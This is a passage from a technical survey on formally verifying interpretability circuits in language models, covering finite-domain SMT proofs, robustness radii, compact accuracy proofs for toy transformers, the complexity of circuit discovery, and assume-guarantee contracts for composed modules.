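This requirement would apply in addition to the limit on reconstruction error, which covers every paraphrase whether or not the model changes its answer. Neither requirement makes the feature list complete. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement network may have no feature for some unsafe concept, so an auditor who reads only the features would miss it.

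## Can a circuit in a language model be proved correct on a finite list of prompts?

A verifier can check every image close to a given photograph, but no other prompt is that close to a given prompt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2 small under shifts to the token embeddings. They estimate that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token swapped, so a region that small contains only the original prompt.

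A contract for text can instead use a declared domain, an explicit finite list of inputs, and the proof covers only those inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) states four properties that a circuit can have on such a list and proves them for several small circuits. The paper is a single-author preprint from May that was heavily revised in July.

### What running every prompt settles

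If a list of prompts D is finite and the ablation is fixed, we can prove or refute a contract on D, apart from rounding errors, by running the circuit and the model on every prompt and recording the largest gap between them.

Somani compares choices instead of logits. Each task has a small set T of candidate tokens, such as the single and double quotation marks, and the choice of a model or circuit F on prompt x is

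d_T(F, x) = the token t in T with the highest logit F_t(x)

The circuit C consists of a set of edges E, with zeros in place of every other edge's signal. P is a reference program, a short piece of code that returns the right token. The four properties are:

1. **Functional equivalence:** for all x in D, d_T(C, x) = P(x).
2. **Edge necessity:** for every edge e in E there is some x in D with d_T(C, x) ≠ d_T(C without e, x).
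3. **Invariance:** for all x and x′ in D that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, d_T(C, x) = d_T(C, x′).
4. **Final-residual robustness:** for all x in D and every shift η with no coordinate larger than ε, adding η to the circuit's final running total leaves its choice unchanged.

The first property compares the circuit C only with the program P, not with the model M. Somani states faithfulness separately, as d_T(C, x) = d_T(M, x) for all x in D, and uses "task circuit" for a circuit that only matches P. If the model gets every prompt in D right, the two properties are equivalent.

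These claims also don't cover tokens outside T. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) points out that in IOI, a third token can have a higher logit than both names. A circuit could therefore pass all four tests even if its top token is neither kind of quotation mark.

Running every prompt shows whether the first three properties hold. Edge necessity for a three-edge circuit on 128 prompts takes at most 384 extra runs, one for each edge and prompt. It removes only one edge at a time, so it can't detect a pair of edges that cancel each other. Invariance takes no extra runs when the reference program P ignores the irrelevant tokens, because a circuit that equals P everywhere on D must ignore them too.

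### What a solver adds

Somani checks these properties with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a violation of each property, and the property holds if the solver proves that there is none. For functional equivalence, a violation is a prompt in D on which the circuit and P disagree.

Somani acknowledges that running every input on a short list is enough to check equivalence on that list, and treats this part of the proof as a check on the encoding. But the fourth property involves η, which can take infinitely many values, so no finite list of runs can cover them.

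When the model's last step is linear, the largest safe shift has a simple formula. Each token has an output vector w, and its logit is the product of w with the final running total r, plus a constant. Let a be the token the circuit chooses, b the other candidate, and m the difference between their logits. A shift η changes m by (w_a − w_b) · η. If no coordinate of η exceeds ε, the change is at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates, which is their ℓ1 distance. The choice is therefore safe for every ε below

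ρ = m / ‖w_a − w_b‖₁

Suppose the running total has three coordinates, r = (1, 0.5, 0.2), with w_a = (2, −1, 0.5) and w_b = (0, 1, −0.5). The logits are 1.6 and 0.4, so the margin m is 1.2. The difference w_a − w_b is (2, −2, 1), which has ℓ1 norm 5, so ρ = 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. The formula is exact, because shifting r by (−0.24, 0.24, −0.24) brings both logits to 0.76.

The radius can also show that the full model makes the same choice as the circuit. The difference between their final running totals is itself a shift, so if the totals differ by less than ρ in every coordinate, the two choices must match. Someone still has to measure that difference on each prompt.

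The formula doesn't apply when the last step is nonlinear. Somani's first models ended in BandNorm, a replacement for the usual normalisation step that uses different linear rules in different cases. The verifier returns "unknown" unless it can first prove that the shift can't move the circuit from one case to another. In one retrained model, exactly half of each task's prompts lay too close to a boundary between cases for the verifier to certify, although a search found no shift that changed the circuit's choice. Removing the normalisation solved the problem.

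Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied continuous shifts at the input end of an ordinary GPT-2 small. They tested two first-layer heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as detecting repeated names. On 60 IOI prompts, head 0.10 attended to the expected name every time, and head 0.1 did so on 36. They then tried to certify that each head's most-attended token stays the same for every shift of up to 0.0005 in the inputs. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1. With shifts of up to 0.001, head 0.10 still passed on 95% of the prompts, but at 0.002 it failed too.

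A missing certificate doesn't prove that the head's attention moves, since the bounds may be too loose. The certificates also cover only where a head attends, which is one step in explaining the circuit. Every head in a circuit could have a certificate, and the circuit's output could still differ from the model's.

### Complete proofs for a tiny model

To make proofs feasible, Somani first built a transformer out of parts that a solver can represent. Somani replaced softmax, which involves exponentials, with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function from scores to weights that can make some weights exactly zero. Somani also replaced LayerNorm, which divides by a standard deviation, with BandNorm, and the smooth function in the MLPs with LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces.

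The model had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to choose the quotation mark that closes a string, and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Somani extracted a three-edge circuit for quotes and a six-edge circuit for brackets, and the solver proved all four properties for both.

When a circuit contains parts the solver can't handle, Somani offers a weaker method. It trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit on the finite domain, then uses the solver to compare a short candidate program with that network. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved the program and the network equivalent. For a quote-tracking circuit, it found an input on which they differ, an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the string with a double quotation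 mark, but the circuit used a single one. The program had matched the circuit on all the examples used to select it.

These programs come from a restricted family of templates, so the counterexample rules out that family but not every simple explanation. Running both functions on the whole finite domain would have found the same disagreement.

At the size of GPT-2, a model with all three replacements trained stably, reaching a validation loss of 3.33, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary model that Somani trained in the same way. But the direct method failed because the solver couldn't handle circuits of this size. Even with sparsemax, attention multiplies one set of unknown numbers by another to get the scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by a third set.

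### Circuits that miss one prompt

The July version returns to GPT-2 scale with a different approach. Somani had tried and failed to find circuits that match the model's choices exactly, including on prompts the search hadn't used, and this failure may be the paper's most useful result.

For this test, a fixed generator produced the prompts without reference to the model's outputs, and a manifest recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each prompt. Somani looked at the held-back prompts, called a gate, only after choosing the circuit, and used each gate only once. An early pilot had shown that the list needed to be built carefully, because its 128 prompts repeated 16 templates eight times each and so had far less variety than their number suggested.

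In the next three generations of domains, the circuits matched on 247 of 256, 255 of 256 and 511 of 512 prompts, so none was exact.

Repeated single failures led Somani to change how the search chose among candidate circuits. Earlier rounds had favoured the circuit with the fewest edges. The new rule, which Somani set before the test, favoured the largest worst-case margin and broke ties by number of edges. The bracket circuit then passed exactly, but it had 340 edges and contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quote circuit still missed one prompt, so the protocol stopped.

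The average results are excellent, but one prompt made the exact claim false. If the 512 prompts had been independent random samples, one failure would bound the failure rate at about 0.9% with 95% confidence. They came from a deterministic generator, so this bound is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a probabilistic contract was achievable.

The bracket circuit shows a drawback of requiring an exact match. A circuit that has to keep every head to match the model on every prompt may satisfy a contract, but it no longer helps a researcher identify which heads produce the behavior. A sparse circuit that matches on all but one prompt in 512 is probably a better explanation. We can't tell from either result whether a sparse exact circuit exists, since the search considers only some of the possible circuits.

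### Building a circuit that can be proved

Somani then inserted an exact circuit into the trained model instead of continuing to search for one there. The method replaces the learned attention rule of selected heads with a symbolic program, turning them into program heads. The program decides which earlier tokens to attend to by combining conditions on their identities and positions with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, it might select every earlier quotation mark.

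The model then needs retraining to use the new heads, and experiments on the small models had shown two ways this can fail. With ordinary training, a model could learn to do the task without using the program, even though the program was still in place. When Somani penalised the model for doing well with individual program heads switched off, the mechanism sometimes moved to another head.

At GPT-2 scale, Somani prevented this by adjusting only the program heads' value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies and how it writes the result. With the program heads switched off, the models before and after the adjustment are identical, so any improvement must come through those heads.

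A new search on this model found a quote-closing circuit with three edges, and Somani verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts. The smallest robustness radius was 0.01515, so on each of these prompts the circuit's choice stays the same under any shift of up to that size in each coordinate of the final running total. Somani measured a standard deviation of about 0.303 in the running total near the output while removing LayerNorm. If the circuit's total has a similar spread, 0.015 is about 5% of one standard deviation, and components outside the circuit could easily add more than that.

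The full run took 66.61 seconds. Preparing the circuit took about 16 seconds, and checking the 1,280 prompts took the rest, about 0.04 seconds each. The checks are fast because the solver has nothing to search for. The program determines exactly where each head attends, and for a given prompt, the sign of each LeakyReLU's input determines which linear piece applies. The circuit's output can then be calculated with exact fractions. To check this shortcut, Somani also verified eight prompts with the full symbolic encoding and got the same results.

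So the main proof is close to the exhaustive run described earlier, except that it uses exact rather than rounded arithmetic and applies the radius formula to each prompt. It shows that a researcher can redesign part of a model until the proof becomes easy, but it doesn't extend what solvers can do with large neural circuits.

This contract covers a mechanism that someone designed, installed and calibrated in a model that already had nonstandard parts, whereas a contract on a circuit found in a model is evidence about how that model works. Somani says the result doesn't verify unmodified GPT-2. The proof also applies to the exported fractions rather than the running program, which rounds its numbers. These results come from one preprint, but its code and per-prompt records are public, so others can repeat the arithmetic.

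### What 1,280 prompts are worth

A fixed list is easier to apply as a precondition than a task name or a cluster of prompts with similar edge scores. A lookup shows whether the list covers a prompt, and the recorded hashes prevent anyone from quietly dropping an awkward prompt later.

A researcher can also run the full model once on each candidate prompt and leave out the ones it gets wrong, without describing what they have in common. This is fair if the claim is only about the prompts that remain, but the list doesn't show whether the model would fail on a new prompt.

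A proof on 1,280 prompts is also weak evidence about other prompts. If the prompts had been drawn at random and played no part in building the circuit, 1,280 successes would put the failure rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't apply because Somani used all of them to choose the programs, calibrate the model and search for the circuit again. Somani makes no claim about held-out prompts and reports a counterexample outside the list. The failed gate, with 511 matches out of 512, was a better kind of evidence about new prompts, although it concerned a different circuit.

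A more basic difficulty is that a table storing the model's answers to all 1,280 prompts would meet the same equivalence claim. The circuit is a much shorter explanation than the table. A three-edge circuit with a readable attention rule can't hold 1,280 separate answers in any obvious way, so its success suggests that it computes something general. The solver doesn't prove this inference, which rests on the circuit's simplicity.

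### How fast a template outgrows a list

An obvious remedy is to lengthen the list, which is easy for IOI because its prompts are built from templates. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reprints templates from the original task, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The number of prompts from this template is the number of ways to fill A and B, multiplied by the number of places and the number of objects. With n names there are n × (n − 1) ways to fill A and B, so doubling the number of names roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

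The table shows how the dataset grows across three versions. The counts are for a template with both a place and an object, in a single name order, assuming the original lists contain 20 places and 20 objects.

| Dataset | Names | Places | Objects | Prompts from one template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 20 | 3.96 million |
| *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* | 216 | 75 | 144 | 502 million |
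| Mueller and colleagues | 166 | 247 | 319 | 2.16 billion |

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each in two name orders, which give about 103 million possible prompts. Thirteen of the templates account for nearly all of these, because the other two have no place or object and together add only 39,600. They measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, less than 0.1% of the total. Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates, which could give about 93 billion prompts if all of them have both slots, and generated 10,000 prompts for each split of their data.

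At Somani's speed of 0.04 seconds per prompt, checking 103 million prompts would take about 47 days, and 93 billion would take about 116 years. An IOI circuit is more complicated than one that closes a quotation mark, so the checks would probably take longer, though many machines could share the work. A determined research group could check the smaller domain, but adding one more slot, such as an adjective with 20 options, would increase the 47 days to more than two and a half years.

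These counts assume zero or mean ablation. Under resampling, 103 million prompts would give about 11 quadrillion pairs.

Before starting the 47-day check, the researcher would also have to choose whether the circuit should match the model or a reference program that always names the right person. The model and the program disagree on about 0.7% of generated sentences, which would be roughly 720,000 prompts if the rate holds across the whole domain.

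A continuous region like the one Ladner and Althoff propose for synonyms would remove the need for a list of prompts, but verifiers can't yet propagate such a region through a whole model. It would be quicker to prove that the names don't matter, because one calculation would then cover every pair. This isn't strictly true of a trained circuit, since GPT-2 small's choice of name can depend even on the object being given.

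## Does understanding a circuit make a proof about the whole model cheaper?

Checking prompts one at a time soon takes too much compute. Understanding a circuit isn't enough by itself to replace millions of these checks with one calculation, because the proof that the circuit matches the model has to account for the whole model.

Suppose it takes 2 hours to prove a property of the model directly, 10 minutes to prove it of the circuit, and 10 hours to prove that the circuit matches the model. Proving n properties takes 2n hours directly and 10 + n/6 hours using the circuit, so the circuit saves time only if there are at least six properties to prove.

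In the worst case, proving that a circuit matches the model is as hard as proving the properties the match is meant to help prove. Equivalence of two networks is coNP-complete, as are several other properties that must hold for every input, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). Any saving therefore has to come from structure in a particular network, which researchers have to find and use in the proof.

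### Turning an explanation into a bound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to use such structure without proving that a separate circuit matches the model. They write a program B that calculates a number from a network's weights, and they prove that for every network M with a given architecture

B(M) ≤ E[score(M, x)]

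The score is 1 if M answers input x correctly and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is the network's accuracy. Running B on a trained network gives a proven lower bound on its accuracy. A record of that run is part of the proof, so the researchers measure the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality, and so does one that runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Writing either program requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that is much faster than running the network on every input and gives a bound well above 0. A wrong explanation can't make the bound false, because the theorem holds for every network, but it usually makes the bound low.

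### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, they give the correct answer for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 20, 22, 19, the head therefore puts about 90% of its attention on 22 and raises the logit for 22 the most. The sequence 21, 21, 22, 21 is harder because the head puts only about 53% of its attention on 22 and the rest on the three copies of 21.

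The brute-force proof runs the network on all the sequences. A shorter proof, which the researchers call cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the fact that the network consists of one attention head and a direct path from the last number to the output:

1. Calculate tables of how much each number attracts attention and how it affects each logit.
2. Consider only "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other, smaller number.
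3. Prove that the network gets a sequence right if it gets right every pure sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and uses only numbers from the original.
4. Use the tables to check each kind of pure sequence, assuming the least favourable order.
5. Count the sequences that step 3 then covers.

Step 3 works because attention produces a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 5s and 20s can't distort the head's output more than the worse of the two could alone. To certify the sequence 5, 20, 22, 19, the researchers only need to check the pure sequences that combine 22 and 19 with either 5s or 20s. There are about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and other number, each with a few possible counts.

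Even this is too many for a large vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which is about 127 trillion when cubed and 2.5 billion when squared. Gross and colleagues therefore also wrote 100 "sub-cubic" proofs in which no step involves three numbers at once. For example, they replace the direct path's effect for the actual last number with the most harmful effect that any last number could have.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
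|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick reduces the slack that comes from bounding two quantities separately. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). If y = 0, f is 10 and g is about −9. If y = 1, f is 0 and g is about 2. The variable z changes g by at most 0.1 either way. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 − 9.1 = −9.1, which combines f from y = 1 with g from y = 0. If we first move g's average over z into f, the new f is 1 or 2 and what remains of g is at least −0.1. The bound is then 0.9, which is the true minimum. The trick works only if g barely depends on z, which the researchers knew from studying how the network works.

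The brute-force figure works out to about 8 million operations per sequence, which seems high for such a small network. But even at 100,000 operations per sequence, the cubic proof would take about 50,000 times fewer operations. The advantage also grows with sequence length. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the operations in the brute-force proof by about 170 billion and those in the cubic proof by about six.

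### What 95.3% promises

The cubic proof guarantees only average accuracy. It allows the network to be wrong on up to 4.7% of sequences, or nearly 790,000, although the true number of errors is closer to 13,000. The bound also assumes that every sequence is equally likely, so a user who mostly sends near-ties such as 21, 21, 22, 21 could see much lower accuracy without contradicting the proof.

It does contain a stronger result, however. Gross and colleagues count a sequence as correct only if the network gets all the relevant pure sequences right, so they have proved that the network answers every counted sequence correctly. The set of counted sequences could serve as the precondition A of a contract whose guarantee is "the network outputs the largest number". A user could check whether a new sequence is covered by looking up the results for its pure sequences. The researchers report only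 the size of this set because they want to bound accuracy.

The guarantee also concerns whether the model's answers are right, not whether a circuit agrees with the model. The explanation helps build the proof, but the bound doesn't establish that the network would still work without the parts the explanation leaves out.

### Worst values for the unexplained parts

Researchers usually test an unexplained part by ablating it. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%, so this part seems unimportant. But a proof has to allow for any value the part could take, so Gross and colleagues assign it the value that harms the network most. They call this pessimal ablation.

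This caution can greatly weaken the bound. The direct path contributes little to the network's answers, but replacing a careful treatment of it with a simpler approximation lowers the bound from 63.3% to about 0.0003%, which is useless.

Errors also add up when several approximations follow one another. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its main pattern, that larger numbers attract more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation but leaves a separate error in each. Since nobody knows how these errors interact, we have to assume in the proof that they combine in the most harmful way. The error bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound is trivial.

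Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, and suspect that networks often have no short explanation for why such errors stay small. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 typically add up to around 1 if their signs are random, but to 100 if all the signs agree.

How loose a bound is can also help researchers judge an explanation. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with its main pattern, and their bounds were generally tighter for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

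### Networks that combine permutations

We can use the same idea to decide between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from applying both. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of the 120 rearrangements.

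Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations for such networks, and Wu and colleagues suggested a third that combines them. Their verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its right answer leads every wrong one.
3. Bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the difference.

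The real network must also give the right answer on the counted inputs. This follows from the same argument that carries a property from a circuit to a model, with the idealised network in place of the circuit. The argument saves effort because the idealised network has the same lead on every pair of rearrangements, so the researchers can find that lead with a single run.

The researchers tried this on 100 trained networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but proved nothing for roughly half. In many of the failures, the network didn't follow their explanation because it either lacked some of the required terms or used different values for a quantity that should be constant. Among the 55 networks without these faults, the average proven lower bound on accuracy was 91.7%.

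One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't refute the explanation, since their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Ablation-style tests weren't decisive either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier researchers' interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't fit, the results still supported it.

The running times leave out the work of finding the explanation. For a single network with 14,400 inputs, it would be far easier to run every input. The method becomes useful when the same explanation fits many networks or when there are too many inputs to run. For 120 rearrangements, the verifier's advantage was only threefold, but in theory it grows in proportion to the number of rearrangements.

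### An MLP as numerical integration

Max-of-4 networks have no MLP, the part of a transformer that is hardest to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that has one. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its MLP has 512 neurons, and there are 3,481 possible inputs.

The network represents each number as a point on several circles, one for each of a few frequencies k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a direction of k(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double this angle. Earlier researchers knew that it did, but only from running every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

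∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, with its height calculated at the neuron's own value of φ and its width given by the neuron's weight.

We can bound the difference between an integral and a sum of rectangles without running any inputs. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x part is linear, so the researchers can handle it separately. For the |x| part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's φ, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. Adding up these errors over the neurons takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, not to the number of input pairs.

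For one frequency in their main network, the values of φ are 0.054 apart on average. If they were evenly spaced and each rectangle were centred on its neuron, the total error would be at most about 0.17, compared with a peak of 4/3 for the integral. The gaps are uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which raises this rough estimate to about 0.31. That is still less than a quarter of the peak, so a bound of this kind is informative about the MLP. Yip and colleagues report non-trivial bounds for the MLP's output, but not a complete proof of the transformer's accuracy.

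### From toy tasks to a small language model

Researchers devised all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads activations from many layers and reconstructs all of them from a single list of features. The proof is meant to bound a model's average loss on a dataset. The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

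The proof follows the crosscoder's reconstruction through the model and bounds how far the real activations can differ from it at each layer. A neuron often responds to several features at once, which makes its output hard to predict from any one of them. The researchers use only the strongest feature at each neuron and count the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for an average of only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron, so the error is large.

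They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features. The strongest feature's share rose to 80%, while the reconstruction error rose by only 20%. But at the same penalty, the crosscoder for the model's second layer preserved about half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary crosscoder.

The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The researchers also haven't worked out the error terms for layer normalisation and have only an initial version for attention. Moving from Max-of-4 to a TinyStories model with several thousand times as many parameters therefore meant losing the end-to-end guarantee.

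Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make a philosophical case for compact proofs but add no new proofs. They compare clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal circuit analysis and compact proofs against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and judge compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Their argument supports using compact proofs to compare explanations, but it does not establish whether compact proofs can certify large models.

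### Typical errors instead of the worst ones

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case values with heuristic estimates of what typically happens, citing *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. This approach treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and revises the estimate when someone finds one. In the example with 10,000 errors, it would put the total at around 1 instead of 100.

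Such an estimate isn't a proof. If training had aligned the errors unnoticed, their total could be close to 100 even with a correct calculation. A heuristic bound also doesn't provide a confidence level as random sampling does, because it depends on an assumption about the network's structure, not on a known sampling procedure. An adversary would attack this assumption by searching for inputs that align the errors.

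Current methods are far from replacing the worst-case steps in a compact proof. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, which relies on a similar presumption, was less accurate than importance sampling, and the layer-by-layer calculation that Parulekar and Liu describe doesn't yet cover trained networks. The crosscoder study still uses worst-case bounds and proposes improving them by splitting the error terms differently and grouping similar tokens.

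### How hard is it to find a good circuit?

A compact proof starts from an explanation that someone has already found. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find a circuit. They treated each neuron in an MLP as a separate component, removed neurons by zero ablation, and required the circuit to reproduce the model's output exactly.

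Deciding whether some circuit with at most u neurons reproduces the model's output on a given input is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every network. If the circuit must match the model on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. Even checking a proposed circuit then means proving that it is equivalent to the model.

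The problem remains intractable even for networks with few layers, few input and output neurons, and small weights, and even if the circuit is also small. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always solve it even approximately, by finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or any chosen percentage, of the smallest. They also rule out three kinds of randomised or occasionally wrong algorithms. Like the NP-completeness result, these limits depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

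Some weaker versions of the problem can be solved efficiently, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and one neuron whose removal breaks it. If we remove neurons one by one in any order, the network works at the start and fails once none are left, so at some step removing a single neuron breaks it. Binary search finds such a step in about 10 runs for a network of 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

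Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes components one at a time, probably succeeds at this easier task. They think this explains why its circuits can look convincing on a dataset but include unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about running time rather than experiments on ACDC's circuits.

These results concern every possible network, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also describe how the required computation grows with size, without setting a minimum for any particular network. Solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, and the search for a circuit on one input can be translated into a form they accept. Hadad and colleagues rely on this practical performance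 to compute their lower bound on circuit size, which also requires solving an NP-complete problem.

Compact proofs avoid part of the difficulty because they don't need the smallest circuit and can return a weak bound when the explanation doesn't fit the model.

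## Do guarantees survive when modules are joined?

Compact proofs don't yet cover whole language models, so one option is to prove something about each module and combine the results. A module is a part with a defined interface that engineers verify separately. A guarantee for every input can carry over in full to the joined system if each module's output meets the next module's assumptions, but failure rates and tolerances usually grow with each module added.

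### The assume-guarantee rule

The simplest version of the rule concerns a system with two parts, M₁ and M₂, that should have some property P. It relies on an assumption A that links them:

1. M₁ has property P whenever A holds.
2. M₂ makes A hold.

The joined system then has property P, and nobody has to analyse it as a whole.

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds whenever a traffic light is red. M₂ is a neural network that labels camera images, and M₁ consists of the braking system and the vehicle. A is the statement "the network outputs 'red' whenever the light is red". M₁ contains no neural network, so standard tools can check it, and only M₂ needs a specialised verifier. Verifying M₂ is still hard, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

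The simple rule doesn't work if the two modules depend on each other. Suppose each module copies the other's output, and each has the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". Both contracts hold, yet both outputs could be 1 forever. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that rules for such cases need an additional argument, such as induction over time. For example, if both outputs start at 0 and each module copies the other's previous output, every later output is 0. Transformer layers don't have this problem within a single forward pass, since each layer reads only from earlier ones.

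### Finding the assumption

The hard part is usually finding an A that M₂ can deliver and that is strong enough for M₁. For systems with a finite number of states, algorithms can build such an assumption step by step. For neural networks, Păsăreanu and colleagues derive it from training data:

1. Group training inputs that lie close together and have the same correct label.
2. Turn each group into a region with a centre c and a radius r.
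3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label as c.
4. Collect the regions for which the proof succeeds into a contract for the network.

For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, researchers started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and proved safety properties for 177 input regions. The network never gives a wrong label in 125 of these regions, while the proofs for the other 52 rule out only particular wrong labels.

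The weaker kind of proof can be enough if M₁ tolerates some errors. For example, if the car also stops for yellow lights, the network only has to avoid labelling a red light green.

The verifier proves that the network gives the same label to every image in a region, but not that every image there shows a red light. That relies on the expectation that inputs close to a dense group of training examples share their correct label. Many images of red lights will also lie outside every verified region. The rule therefore guarantees only that the car stops if the light is red and the image lies in a verified region for red lights.

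### Checking the assumption in use

The system can check at run time whether an input lies in a verified region by measuring its distance from each region's centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest also requiring the network's estimated uncertainty to be below a threshold. If the check fails, the system should take a fail-safe action, such as braking the car. If the verified regions covered few real images, the car would be safe but would brake too often to be useful.

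*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for robots and vehicles that contain large neural networks. When an assumption fails, it recommends that the module report "unknown" or a degraded status, along with its confidence and the source of its information, so that later modules don't treat a guess as a fact. It also recommends Simplex, in which a monitor watches a capable learned controller and hands over to a simpler, verified one if it detects a violation. For the handover to help, the simpler controller needs a contract that doesn't depend on the failed assumption.

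The same idea works for circuits. If a contract holds for every activation in a box, a monitor for GPT-2 small has to check that each of the 768 coordinates is within its lower and upper limits. If any coordinate is outside its limits, the system can run the original component instead of the circuit.

A probabilistic contract is harder to monitor because a monitor can't detect a change in the input distribution from a single input. It would have to collect many inputs and compare them with the test data, and the module might already have made many errors by the time the difference becomes clear.

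### Two ways to put probability into a contract

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, attach the probability to whether a module satisfies its contract. The module controls some of its variables, and its surroundings control the rest. Some of the surrounding variables follow a probability distribution written into the contract, and the others can take any value. A module satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random variables take values for which the guarantee holds whatever values the other variables take.

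For a circuit, x could be random while the surrounding signals z take any value in Z:

Pr over x ( for all z in Z: |m(C, x, z) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ ) ≥ β

This is stricter than a contract in which both x and z are random, because a single bad z makes x count as a failure.

Delahaye and Caillaud allow two modules to be joined if they share no random variables and neither controls a random variable of the other. If the modules have levels β₁ and β₂, the joined system has level β₁ × β₂. The joined system works whenever each module's random variables take a value for which that module works whatever else happens. The joined contract treats the two sets of random variables as independent, so the probability of drawing such a pair of values is at least β₁ × β₂. For example, two modules with levels of 0.99 have a joined level of 0.9801.

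The layers of a network don't meet the conditions, because the second layer's input is the first layer's output. Delahaye and Caillaud handle this case with a wrapper, an extra module with a switch that passes on either a random value or the first module's actual output. The second module's contract then has to allow any value for that input, rather than treating it as random. If the module fails on 1% of possible inputs and nothing else in the contract rules them out, its level drops from 0.99 to 0.

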